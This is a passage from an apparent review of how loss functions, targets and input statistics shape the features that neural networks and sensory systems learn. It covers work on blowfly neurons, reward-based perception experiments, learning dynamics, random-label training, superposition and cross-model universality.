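The exponent is more credible because it can also be derived without fitting. In *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023) consider an animal that repeatedly chooses between two items drawn from its environment and can't tell them apart if they produce the same response level. Infomax is the best code if the animal needs to make as few mistakes as possible. If reward is proportional to the stimulus and the animal needs to lose as little reward as possible,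 the number of levels should be proportional to frequency to the power 2/3, which is the code for p = 1/2. However, nobody knows how contrast relates to reward for a blowfly, and Schaffner and colleagues call the match anecdotal.

Recordings from another blowfly neuron, H1, show how hard it is to infer a loss from a neuron's responses. H1 responds to horizontal motion, and Park and Pillow found that p = 5.75 fitted its responses best if they assumed the bell-curve distribution of motion used in the laboratory. When they instead assumed a distribution with more frequent extremes, closer to what a fly experiences in free flight, the best exponent rose to 8.5. Making fast motion more common shifts capacity towards it, and so does penalising large errors more heavily, so different pairs of input distribution and loss can explain much the same responses. Separating the effects of distribution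 and loss requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed.

### Different pay for the same stimuli

Schaffner and colleagues did such an experiment with people. Participants saw two striped patches at a time and had to choose the one whose stripes were closer to a 45-degree diagonal. Horizontal and vertical stripes were the most common, as they are in natural scenes, and appeared over three times as often as diagonal ones. In the accuracy condition, participants earned 15 Swiss francs for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. In the reward condition, they earned money for whichever patch they chose, from 1 franc for horizontal or vertical stripes up to 46 francs for a perfect diagonal. The two conditions had the same distribution of angles and nearly the same median accuracy (77%) and median pay per choice.

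Under the reward scheme, each degree of error costs one franc, so confusing two similar patches costs little. People lose more money where their perception is coarse, because they confuse angles that are further apart. An infomax code is coarsest for the rarest angles, the diagonals, so the theory predicts that people in the reward condition should move some capacity from common angles to diagonals. If all angles were equally common, the best code would be the same in both conditions. The loss affects how closely the code follows the input distribution.

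The researchers modelled perceptual precision at angle s as

precision(s) = k · f(s)^q

where f(s) is the angle's frequency, k the overall capacity and q how closely precision follows frequency. In theory, q should be 2 for accuracy and 4/3 for reward. In the reward condition, k stayed the same during training while q fell by 0.29 (± 0.15). By the end, q was 0.38 (± 0.14) lower than in the accuracy condition, a little over half the predicted gap of 0.67.

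To test whether this was a change in how people see or only in how they choose, the researchers also had participants rotate a patch to match one they had just seen, before and after training. After reward training, their answers became more consistent for diagonals relative to horizontal and vertical stripes. In the first experiment, 25 people trained in both conditions. In the second, 61 people trained in one condition each, with patches at only two of four screen positions. Reward training had an effect only at the trained positions. This suggests a change early in perception, because early visual areas process different positions separately, whereas a new decision strategy should carry over to all of them.

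The evidence is only suggestive. For the effects in the matching task, the estimated probability that the true effect was zero or went the other way was about 4%. The rarest angles were also the best paid, so participants may simply have attended more to valuable patches. Schaffner and colleagues propose a test that could separate these explanations by making low-paid stimuli rare too. Their theory predicts that people would then perceive those stimuli better as well.

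### Predicting instead of reconstructing

Changing the target can change a code, just as changing the loss can. An encoder for the same film can be optimized to recover recent frames or to predict later ones. Chalk, Marre and Tkačik (2018), in *Toward a unified theory of efficient, predictive, and sparse coding*, compared these two goals in a single framework. They found that when noise is low, the best code for the past always decorrelates its inputs, while the best code for the future may decorrelate them or make them more correlated, depending on the stimulus statistics. For example, if part of a signal persists while the rest flickers at random, averaging over successive moments keeps the persistent part and reduces the flicker, but the averages are correlated because they overlap. For naturalistic films, the two goals also led to different kinds of sensitivity to motion and different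 levels of sparseness.

Their earlier work shows how a target can remove a feature altogether. Chalk, Marre and Tkacik (2016), in *Relevant sparse codes with variational information bottleneck*, looked for the representation Z that maximises

I(Z; Y) − γ I(Z; X)

where X is the input, Y is the information that matters, and γ is a price on each bit retained about the input. This is the *information bottleneck*. They made small images from three bars at random angles, added noise to produce X, and used the clean image as Y. With evenly spread noise, the code recovered the bars. When the noise formed vertical streaks, the code avoided spending bits on vertical features, and a vertical bar could not be reconstructed from it even when the test image had no noise at all. Vertical bars were as common as before. The streaks did change the input statistics, but by adding vertical structure, which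 should make vertical features more useful for reproducing the noisy input.

Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, compared prediction with sparse reconstruction on the same natural sounds and films. Their predictive network had to predict the next 15 milliseconds of sound from the previous 200, or the eighth film frame from the previous seven. Both methods learned oriented, edge-like features from the films. For both sounds and films, the predictive network's features gave most weight to the latest moments, while the reconstruction features did not favor recent input, because a reconstruction has to reproduce every moment in the window equally well. For sounds, the predictive features also typically combined brief excitation with longer inhibition, like neurons the researchers had recorded in the auditory cortex of ferrets.

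The models differed in more than their targets, because the predictive network limited the size of its weights and the sparse code limited the activity of its units. But among the predictive networks, those that predicted future sounds better also learned features more like the ferrets' (r² = 0.8 across 55 settings). For sparse coding, better reconstruction did not make the features more similar to the ferrets'.

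### When capacity is ample

Someone who thinks that data statistics decide features can accept these results and reply that they depend on limited capacity. With enough capacity, a representation can identify the input exactly, which leaves no uncertainty and so minimizes entropy, summed deviation and summed variance at the same time. Codes that are optimal under different losses can then all preserve the same information about the input.

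*Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* (Clark and Fitzgerald, 2024) gives a simple example. An object moves left or right with equal probability, at a speed that varies. Its direction carries one bit of information and its speed may carry many, so an encoder that maximises information gives priority to speed. But estimating velocity requires the direction first, because combining the right speed with a guessed direction gives a root-mean-square error of √2 times the speed, which is worse than always answering zero. The conflict disappears if the encoder has room to transmit both.

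In the two-pixel example, the effect of the loss depends on the signal power. Suppose each output adds independent noise of variance 1. In Park and Pillow's model, infomax always divides the signal power equally between the pixels' sum and difference. Under squared error, the best code puts all the power into the sum until the total reaches about 3.4, and only then starts to encode the difference. Below that level, the loss determines whether the code includes the difference at all. At a power of 100, both codes preserve both features, leaving at most about 5% of either feature's variance uncertain.

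Even then, the representations differ. At a power of 100, infomax outputs are uncorrelated, while the squared-error code's outputs have a correlation of about 0.63 because that code still gives the sum more power. A linear probe would read both features well from either code, but a comparison based on variance, such as CKA, could still show a difference. As capacity grows, the loss stops affecting which features are present long before it stops affecting which are prominent.

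The reply fails if information has to pass through a narrow or noisy stage. Schaffner and colleagues trained artificial networks on their striped-patch task, with a noisy layer that limited how much information reached the later layers. They trained a network for accuracy, froze everything up to and including the noisy layer, and retrained the rest for reward. However large they made the later layers, the network still lost more reward than one trained for reward from the start, because those layers could not recover information the noisy layer had lost. The gap closed when they unfroze the early layers. The layer before the noisy one showed a weaker version of the same shift towards diagonals, although training did not explicitly penalize information there.

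The reply also fails when the objective penalizes information, no matter how much capacity the network has. Under the information bottleneck, any penalty weight γ above zero favors dropping information that is irrelevant to Y. If capacity is instead limited to a fixed amount, a network with room to spare can keep irrelevant information without increasing its loss, but keeping it doesn't reduce the loss either. Reconstruction losses avoid this problem because retaining any part of the input reduces them at least a little, which isn't true of a loss on labels.

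## How training combines input statistics with the target

What a network learns depends both on how its inputs vary and on how the target depends on them. Suppose, for example, that each input consists of a brightness x₁ with variance 9 and a redness x₂ with variance 1, which are independent and have mean zero.

### One hidden unit

If the network has a single hidden unit that computes a weighted sum, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, then every output is a multiple of h. The network can therefore keep only one direction of the input.

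If the target is the input itself and the loss is squared error, a unit that keeps brightness leaves an error of 1, which is the variance of redness. A unit that keeps redness leaves an error of 9. Mixing the two doesn't help, since a unit that computes x₁ + x₂ leaves 1.8. The best unit therefore tracks brightness, the first principal component of these inputs. A designer who wants redness instead can weight the errors differently or change the target:

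| Target and loss | Loss if the unit keeps brightness | Loss if it keeps redness |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers, equal weights | **1** | 9 |
| Both numbers, errors in redness count 5 times | **5** | 9 |
| Both numbers, errors in redness count 20 times | 20 | **9** |
| Redness only | 1 | **0** |

The network keeps redness instead of brightness only when errors in redness count more than nine times as much as errors in brightness, because brightness has nine times the variance. Multiplying the weight on redness errors by five would not change the feature. If redness is the only target, the network keeps redness whatever the variances are, because keeping brightness would not reduce the error.

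For uncorrelated inputs like these, keeping xᵢ reduces the squared error on an output y by

cov(xᵢ, y)² / var(xᵢ)

With several outputs, the reductions add up, each multiplied by its output's weight in the loss. When the target is the input itself, the formula gives the variance of xᵢ, so the input statistics alone determine how the features rank. The formula gives zero when the target doesn't depend on xᵢ.

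### The order of learning

Now suppose the network has room for both numbers and has to output y = x₁ + x₂. It has no hidden layer, only two weights that start at zero. Half the mean squared error is

L = ½ [ 9(1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² ]

*Gradient flow* is an idealised form of training in which each weight changes continuously, at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

dw₁/dt = 9(1 − w₁)  and  dw₂/dt = 1 − w₂

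The solutions are w₁ = 1 − e^(−9t) and w₂ = 1 − e^(−t). At t = 0.25 the weights are about 0.89 and 0.22. By then the mean squared error has fallen from 10 to 0.71, of which redness accounts for 0.61. Both weights eventually reach 1, but a network whose training stopped at t = 0.25 would give redness little weight. The target depends equally on both inputs, so the input statistics determine which one the network learns first.

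Giving redness a larger coefficient in the target would not make its weight converge faster. If the target were x₁ + 5x₂, the weight on redness would approach 5 instead of 1, but at t = 0.25 it would still have covered only 22% of the distance. In a network with one layer of weights, the target determines each weight's final value, and the variance of the weight's input determines how fast it gets there. Dividing brightness by 3 before training would give both inputs a variance of 1, so the network would learn them at the same pace.

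### What a hidden layer changes

With a hidden layer, the target affects the pace too. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for linear networks with two layers of weights. They assumed inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and broke the covariance between inputs and outputs into *modes*. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two vary together. If a is the strength the network has learned so far, then

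τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ depends on the learning rate. The factor a appears because the two layers multiply each other, so each layer can learn a mode only as fast as the other already transmits it. A mode that the network barely represents hardly grows at first, then rises steeply and levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s.

If brightness and redness are both rescaled to variance 1 and the network is trained to output their original values, the modes have strengths 3 and 1. A network without a hidden layer learns both at the same rate, reaching half strength at t = 0.69 (in units of τ). In a network with a hidden layer whose modes start at 0.001, brightness reaches half strength at 1.33, when redness is still at 1.4% of its final value, and redness reaches half strength at 3.45. Rescaling the inputs doesn't equalise the learning rates in the network with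 a hidden layer, because the target still has more variance in brightness.

Saxe and colleagues show that if the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the network can settle only on the strongest modes, because every other resting point is unstable. When the inputs have unequal variances, the feature a network learns first can still differ from the one it finally keeps. This happens, for example, when a network with one hidden unit receives the original brightness and redness, and its target is brightness plus five times redness. From small weights, brightness starts to grow at rate 9 and redness at rate 5, so the unit learns brightness first. But keeping redness leaves an error of only 9, compared with 25 for keeping brightness. After a plateau, the unit drops brightness and learns redness, so the feature it represents depends on how long it has trained.

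The statistics of the targets can produce features that the inputs don't contain. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that receives the name of a living thing and lists its properties. The inputs for a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose have nothing in common, but the canary and the salmon can both move. Each item also has a property of its own, such as the rose's petals. The distinction between animals and plants explains more of the target than the one between birds and fish, so it forms a stronger mode (a pattern of correlation between inputs and targets), and the network learns it first. If every item had only its own property, all modes would be equally strong and the network would form no such groups.

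These results are for linear networks. In one simulation with hierarchical data, Saxe and colleagues found that a nonlinear network followed nearly the same learning curves, but they expect this to depend on the problem. Results from ordinary networks are similar. *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study how networks change during training, reviews work in which classifiers first learn the average of each class, then covariances, then more complex statistics. Early in training, language models' predictions follow the frequencies of single words, then pairs, then triples. The paper also raises a different explanation, that networks may favour patterns that occur often, and simple patterns may be more common in nature or in the data people collect.

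### Photographs with random labels

If the target carries no information about the input, only the input statistics can shape the features. Badger's comparison did not establish whether noise images or random labels had prevented edge filters from forming. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) used natural photographs with random labels in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*

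When a network is trained on random labels and its inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the first-layer weights provably have the same principal components as the data. The proof uses symmetry. For example, suppose the inputs are brightness and redness, which are uncorrelated. Reversing the sign of redness in every input doesn't change the distribution of inputs, and the labels are still random. Training is therefore just as likely to produce a unit with weights (w₁, w₂) as one with weights (w₁, −w₂), so the two weights are uncorrelated across many units. Their principal components must then be brightness and redness, as in the data. The result holds for any number of labels and any learning rate.

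An untrained network also passes this test, because its random weights vary equally in every direction and so have no principal components that could conflict with those of the data. Training changes how much the weights vary along each component. In the experiments, this variation usually increased with the component's variance in the data, then decreased for the components with the largest variance. Maennel and colleagues suggest that high-variance components learn faster, but that training limits the very largest so that they don't dominate the others. They found similar curves for random and real labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A first-layer filter receives only a small patch of pixels, which contains little information about the object.

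The researchers then tested whether these weights are useful. They trained VGG16, a standard image classifier, on 20,000 photographs with random labels, and then on 25,000 other photographs. The second stage went faster than training from scratch, whether its labels were real or random. They had scaled the weights back to their original size between stages, so larger weights alone do not explain the speedup. When the second-stage labels were real, however, the network's final accuracy on new photographs was lower than with training from scratch.

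In a smaller network, they reproduced the benefit without training on random labels at all. They computed the principal components of image patches, used them to set the filters of the first layer, passed the photographs through that layer, and repeated the procedure for the next. They then trained the network on real labels:

| Layers set from image statistics | Test accuracy after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
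|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% |
| First | 33% | 55% |
| First two | 37% | 56% |
| First three | 40% | 56% |

The last row matches a network that took its first three layers from training on random labels. So the useful part of what this network learned from random-label training came from the photographs. It helped mostly early in training, adding nine points after 100 steps and three after 1,000.

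With other initial weights and a different number of random classes, training on random labels slowed the second stage. Units in the later layers had specialised in the memorised examples, and when the labels changed, many of them stopped responding to any image, which left the network with less capacity for the new task. Widening the layers reduced the problem. Because specialised later layers can hide a benefit in the earlier ones, a researcher who measured only overall training speed could conclude that the network had learned nothing useful from the photographs.

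This answers only part of the question about edge filters. Photographs do shape the first layer when the labels are random, but the effect is a statistical pattern across many filters. Maennel and colleagues note that it is hard to see in any single filter.

### One quantity behind many losses

Random labels are an extreme case because they don't depend on the input at all. For other targets, Xu and Zheng (2024), in *Dependence Induced Representations*, describe the dependence between an input x and a target y by

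k(x, y) = P(x, y) / ( P(x) P(y) ) − 1

This is zero everywhere if x and y are independent, and positive where they occur together more often than chance would predict. It can be written as a sum:

k(x, y) = Σᵢ σᵢ fᵢ(x) gᵢ(y)

Here f₁ and g₁ are the function of the input and the function of the target that correlate most strongly with each other, and σ₁ is their correlation. Each later pair is the most strongly correlated one that is uncorrelated with all earlier pairs. The functions f₁, f₂, … form a list f\*(x) that holds all the information the input contains about the target and nothing else.

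Xu and Zheng prove that, for a large family of losses, the best features have the form

features(x) = φ( f\*(x) )

where only φ depends on the loss. The family includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for labels, and the hinge loss of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Losses in the family meet two conditions. They don't depend on how the inputs and targets are coded, and they never increase when the features drop distinctions that are irrelevant to the target. To rule out features that carry harmless extra information, the loss also needs a small penalty, for example on the size of the features.

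Suppose the inputs are photographs of red and blue cars and vans, with colour and vehicle type independent, and the target is the word "car" or "van". A red car and a blue car have the same k with each word, so f\* doesn't distinguish them, and neither do the best features under any loss in the family. If the target is instead a caption such as "red car", f\* includes colour, and all of these losses can use it. If the network has too few units to represent all of f\*, the loss can affect which parts the network keeps, but it can't make colour useful when the target doesn't depend on it.

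Changing the target can therefore matter more than changing the loss. The earlier results on CLIP fit this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues changed its accuracy only slightly by replacing the loss, while Santurkar and colleagues found that the captions' content mattered a good deal.

Squared error on pixels is outside the family because it depends on the scale of the pixel values, so weighting the errors could switch the hidden unit from brightness to redness. Even if the theorem had applied, it would not have narrowed the choice, because f\* identifies the input completely when the target is the input. The loss formula has the most influence over features when the target contains all the information in the input.

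The theorem also explains *neural collapse*, in which a classifier trained for a long time gives nearly the same last-layer representation to every training image of a class. In a typical training set, each image appears once, with one label, so the image determines the label within that set. Then f\* and the best features depend only on the label. Xu and Zheng conclude that collapse follows from how the labels depend on the training images and is common to many losses.

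The theorem describes the best possible features for a network that could compute any function. Real networks often keep more information about their inputs than those features contain. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes of two clusters each. They changed only the activation function, which converts a unit's weighted sum into its output. Networks with *tanh*, an S-shaped function, came to represent mainly the two classes, while networks with *ReLU*, which outputs zero for any negative sum, also kept the four clusters apart. During training, other groupings of the clusters became easier to decode from the ReLU networks and harder to decode from the tanh networks.

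A ReLU unit learns only from inputs that activate it. If its random starting weights make it respond to one cluster, training strengthens that response, so different units specialise in different clusters. A tanh unit learns most from the inputs to which it responds weakly, which evens out its responses within a class. The data and objective were the same for both networks, so neither can explain the difference in what the networks learned.

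### Irrelevant and redundant features

Natural photographs don't allow exact control over which features predict the label, so Hermann and Lampinen generated images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to identify one of these properties, and fitted linear probes for all three before and after training.

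When the properties were independent, training on each task made the target property easier to decode, unless a probe could already decode it perfectly. Training also made the other two properties harder to decode than in the untrained network, which supports the view that objectives decide what features a network learns. But probes could still decode those two with above-chance accuracy, even though f\* in this experiment would contain only the target property.

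In another experiment, two properties each predicted the label perfectly, so the target gave the networks no reason to prefer either. The networks still consistently favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Colour was also the easiest property for probes to decode from an untrained network, followed by shape and then texture. The neglected property sometimes became harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted every label. In a third experiment, a property such as colour was only correlated with the target shape, so using it would have helped the networks little. They suppressed such properties by about the same amount whatever the strength of the correlation, until it was very high.

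Networks can even rely more on an easy feature than on a harder one that predicts the label more reliably. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits that contained two features predictive of the label. A single layer could compute the easy feature, while the hard one required combining digits nonlinearly. The hard feature was right 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy one even when it was right only 80% of the time. The training set had only 256 examples, and hard features take more examples to learn, so a larger set might have changed how much the networks relied on each feature.

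The researchers also compared whole representations by correlating the distances between images in one network with those in another. Networks trained to name different properties were less similar to each other than a trained network was to an untrained one, so the task changed the representation a good deal. The similarity between two networks trained on the same task depended on the property, averaging 0.62 for shape but only 0.41 for texture.

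A network can learn a redundant feature even if that feature doesn't affect its answers. Researchers joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Every network they trained answered from the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) later returned to this task, examined the strongest components of trained networks separately, and found that the networks generally do learn features from the photograph too.

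### Equal use, unequal prominence

A network that has to output two features separately must learn both, but the easier one can still dominate the representation. Lampinen and colleagues found that the easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while it was learning the hard one.

Learning order is only one cause of this dominance, as Lampinen and colleagues showed in their follow-up. A network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, each of which leaves a different pattern of activity. The researchers therefore counted the variance explained by every pattern of the digits on which the hard feature depends, not just by the feature itself. This change alone left a large gap. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and for some features it slightly reversed.

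Data statistics also affect how prominent a feature is. In a network that output several features without error, those present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to frequent features receiving more updates and so being learned earlier. But part of the gap comes from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.09 if it is present in 10% of inputs and 0.25 if it is present in 50%, so the rarer feature would explain less variance even if the network represented both with directions of the same length.

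Details of the target matter too. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, features that the network had to output early tended to explain more variance than those it output later. Features with many possible values explained more than features with two. Architecture could reverse the usual bias toward easy features. Ordinary image networks and ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, both learned colour fastest, but the ordinary networks represented colour most strongly and the ResNets represented shape most strongly. None of these differences changed which features the networks could output.

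### Frequency and weight in the loss

A network with too few units for every useful feature has to leave some out. For a network that learns many tasks at once, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, proved a version of the rule for brightness and redness. Each task is a linear regression that occurs with frequency π, and each of its features has a strength λ, the amount of variance it accounts for in that task's target. The best shared layer of N units keeps the N features with the largest values of

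π × λ

If one task makes up 90% of the examples and another 10%, a feature of the rarer task has to be more than nine times as strong to displace one from the common task. Multiplying the loss on the rarer task's examples by nine would make up for their rarity, because training minimises the average loss, in which frequency and weight appear only as a product. For whole examples, adding more data of one kind is therefore equivalent to giving that kind more weight in the objective, and no one can tell from the finished features which method a designer used.

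Huang and colleagues tested the theory on language models based on OLMo, an open model design, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted artificial tasks into ordinary training text, including one that required comparing two words according to a hidden order. The inserted examples ranged in frequency from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller ones did, and probes found more of the relevant features in the larger models.

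The theory describes the best final solution, but learning also depended on when the examples appeared. With the total number of examples fixed, models learned less when the examples came in widely spaced clumps. Small models improved a little after each clump and then lost the gain, because learning from ordinary text overwrote the same weights. Larger models kept more of the gain until the next clump. The experiments did not include the largest current models or much longer training runs.

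A nonlinear network has another option, which is to store several features in overlapping directions. This is *superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a small network that compresses n features into m < n units and reconstructs them. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

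where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction of feature xᵢ and Iᵢ is its weight, which the researchers call its importance. A linear network stores the m most important features and drops the rest. With ReLU outputs, the network does the same if features are active all the time. As they become rarer, it starts to store more features than it has units, often by placing two in exactly opposite directions.

A case with two features and one unit shows why. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. The first has weight 1, and the second has a smaller weight I. If the network stores only the first, the best it can do for the second is to output its average, which costs I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores both in opposite directions, positive activity means the first feature and negative activity the second. Errors then occur only when both are active at once, and cost (1 + I)p²/6.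 Sharing is cheaper when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

| Weight of the second feature | The features share the unit if each is active less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% of the time |
| 0.1 | 16% of the time |
| 0.01 | 2% of the time |

This comparison covers only two arrangements, and training can find others, but it shows how frequency and weight jointly decide whether the network stores a feature. Dropping a pair of features active 1% of the time with weight 10 adds about as much loss as dropping a pair active 10% of the time with weight 1. But the rarer pair collides a hundredth as often, so sharing adds only a tenth as much loss. Raising either a feature's weight or its frequency increases the loss from dropping it, but raising its frequency also creates more collisions.

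When all features are equally important, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes networks that store no more features than they have units, networks that store more but leave some out, and networks that store all of them. The outcome depends on the data and the number of units. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that networks with little superposition represent frequent features almost fully and the rest hardly at all.

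Architecture also affects which features a network represents and how. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that networks which send each input to a few specialised subnetworks allocate features differently from ordinary ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that maps of which features share units show the solutions training reached, which may not be the best ones. The toy models also start from a list of independent features that the researchers wrote. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks, where nobody has such a list.

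## Visual features that survive a change of task

Networks trained on the same photographs for different tasks share some features. How many they share depends heavily on which tasks the experimenter includes and how sharing is scored.

### Scoring what networks share

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared nine networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet photographs. The training tasks included classifying objects, matching crops, identifying how far a photograph had been rotated from upright, and solving jigsaw puzzles.

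The researchers showed every network the same new photographs and recorded each channel's strongest response anywhere in the image, which discards information about where things are. They then computed the principal components of each layer's responses, which gave 43,132 dimensions across the nine networks. To score a dimension d, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its value from all the layers of another network, and measured the correlation r between predicted and actual values on photographs left out of the fit. They did this with each of the other eight networks and took the median:

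universality(d) = median( r(d, 1), r(d, 2), …, r(d, 8) )

A score near 1 means that a linear formula can recover the same information from most of the other networks. But because the score is a median, a dimension still scores 0.8 if five networks predict it with a correlation of 0.8 and the other three can't predict it at all, so a high score doesn't prove that a feature survives every change of task. The score can also be too low, because the regressions used only 872 photographs. A feature that appears in only a handful of them will be hard to predict even if all nine networks have it.

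Most dimensions scored close to 0, but a small minority at every depth scored high. In the layer before the output, the 100 highest-scoring dimensions grouped photographs by content, such as food, animals or sports. Their arrangement of the photographs correlated at 0.37 with a language model's arrangement of the captions, compared with zero for the 100 lowest-scoring dimensions.

Chen and Bonner also predicted each dimension from brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same photographs. The more universal a dimension was, the better the scans predicted it (correlation of 0.68). Hardly any dimensions both matched the brain well and occurred in only a few networks. Chen and Bonner conclude that the details of a network's task contribute relatively little to making its features resemble the brain's.

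As a control, they repeated the analysis on 20 untrained networks. These also shared some dimensions, since natural images produce regular patterns even when passed through random filters. Universality and brain similarity correlated at 0.84, higher than in the trained networks, so that correlation alone does not show learning. But the brain scans predicted the most universal dimensions much less well in the untrained networks than in the trained ones. The untrained networks' dimensions mainly tracked broad patterns of light and dark and had almost no relation to the captions. Training therefore added shared features that random filters do not produce.

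### Two dozen tasks on the same rooms

Nine tasks are a small sample, and researchers designed several of them to produce features useful for recognising objects. Taskonomy, a public collection of about four million photographs of indoor scenes, covers a wider range, with a ResNet-50 trained for each of about two dozen tasks. The tasks fall into four types: semantic (such as naming objects), 3D (such as estimating which way surfaces face), geometric (such as finding vanishing points) and 2D (such as detecting edges or removing noise).

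*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* includes 25 of these networks in a set of 162. For each network, the study computed the similarity between every pair of 22,248 photographs of objects and reduced the table of similarities to 50 dimensions. It then paired these one-to-one with the dimensions of every other network. A dimension's universality score was its average agreement with its matches, corrected for chance, and scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. People who looked at the photographs that weighed most on each dimension found 78% of the least universal dimensions uninterpretable, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions represented kinds of objects.

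The study's conclusion that no single design choice explains universality rests on comparisons that vary one choice at a time. Three of them give an estimate of how much of the variation between networks' average scores the choice explains:

| What varied | Networks | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task, on Taskonomy's photographs | 23 | 60% |
| Crop matching, caption matching or both, on the same web photographs | 9 | 38% (not significant) |
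| Architecture, with all networks trained to classify ImageNet | 64 | 7% (not significant) |

The first row shows a large effect of the objective. Semantic tasks produced the most widely shared dimensions, followed by 3D, geometric and 2D tasks. The second row is weak evidence either way, because nine networks were too few to distinguish even a sizeable effect from chance. The objective also mattered in another experiment, where further training towards human judgments of which objects are alike raised the universality of eight out of nine networks.

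Still, all four types of Taskonomy network scored low, with averages between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole set. The study attributes this to their narrow tasks. The training photographs may also be partly responsible, because even the networks that learned to name objects and scenes scored well below the median.

### Changing the photographs

The same study found little effect from changing the training data. Six networks trained on the standard version of ImageNet scored about the same as six trained on a much larger version. Seven CLIP networks that shared an architecture and objective but were trained on different web collections differed less from one another than seven networks picked at random.

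These collections are very similar, so this is only a weak test of how much the data matter. Konkle and Alvarez (2022) ran a stronger test in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, training crop-matching networks with the same architecture on objects, scenes, close-up faces and mixtures of these. The choice of photographs changed the correlation between the networks and human brain scans by less than 0.044 on average. The exception was the network trained only on faces, which was clearly worse at matching responses to objects shown at different angles. It did better on a second set of pictures, of everyday objects, matching responses in the most advanced visual region they studied as well as the network trained on ImageNet did.

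*Characterizing universal object representations* scored four of these networks for universality. The network trained only on faces averaged 0.056, while those trained on varied objects averaged 0.102 to 0.106. Chen and Bonner also examined four of these networks and found that they shared some dimensions despite being trained on different photographs. The shared dimensions were again the ones most like the brain's. A network can apparently learn some of the common dimensions from almost any natural photographs, but it needs varied photographs to learn the rest.

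### Learning where instead of what

Computer-generated images give more control over what varies. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, used a 3D graphics engine to make 1.3 million images. Each shows one object, from one of 117 categories, at a random position, distance and angle against a random background. They then trained networks with the same architecture to estimate different properties of these images. Some networks learned to estimate the object's distance from the camera without any information about what the object was.

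Measured by CKA, the early and middle layers' representations in networks trained for different tasks were often at least as similar as those in networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. The networks diverged only in the last few layers, and the networks trained to estimate rotation diverged most.

Xie and colleagues also scored the networks on Brain-Score, a public set of tests. Its neural tests measure how well a network's best layer predicts recordings from monkeys' neurons. The table includes scores for V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, and for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which responds to whole objects. The behavioural test measures how closely the choices read from a network's second-to-last layer match those primates make when telling objects apart.

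| What the network learned to report | V4 | IT | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.387 | 0.246 | 0.020 |
| Distance | 0.577 | 0.472 | 0.107 |
| Position in the image | 0.580 | 0.480 | 0.072 |
| Rotation | 0.568 | 0.460 | 0.171 |
| Category | 0.582 | 0.501 | 0.440 |
| Category, on ImageNet photographs | 0.590 | 0.557 | 0.416 |

A network trained to output only distance predicted V4 neurons almost as well as one trained on 117 categories. In IT, it achieved 89% of the category network's improvement over an untrained network, but in the behavioural test it scored a quarter as high. The layers that best predict neurons mostly come before the networks diverge, while the behavioural test uses a layer after that point. The neural scores alone would therefore suggest that the task hardly matters. The neural result may also be less general than the table suggests, because in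 a wider group of five tests on IT, the spatial networks did significantly worse than the category networks in two and better in one.

To find out why the networks were so alike, Xie and colleagues changed the images and kept the task the same. They trained networks to estimate distance, position or rotation on images from just one category, and compared them with networks that had seen all 117. Linear probes decoded category better from the middle layers of the networks that had seen all 117, although no network had been trained to report category. Similarly, networks trained on tasks other than position represented position better in their middle layers when the object's place in the training images varied than when the camera always pointed at the object.

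This is the most direct evidence here that input statistics can cause a network to learn a feature. The objective may still have contributed, because making a property vary can also make it useful for the task. The researchers scaled all the objects to have equal longest sides, so a ball and a pencil at the same distance cover very different areas of the image. A network that estimates distance from size therefore has to allow for shape, though less so when all the objects belong to one category. Rotation depends on category even more directly, since the engine measures it from a standard pose for each object. The link between position and category is less obvious, as Xie and colleagues note, although recognising an object could help a network separate it from the background.

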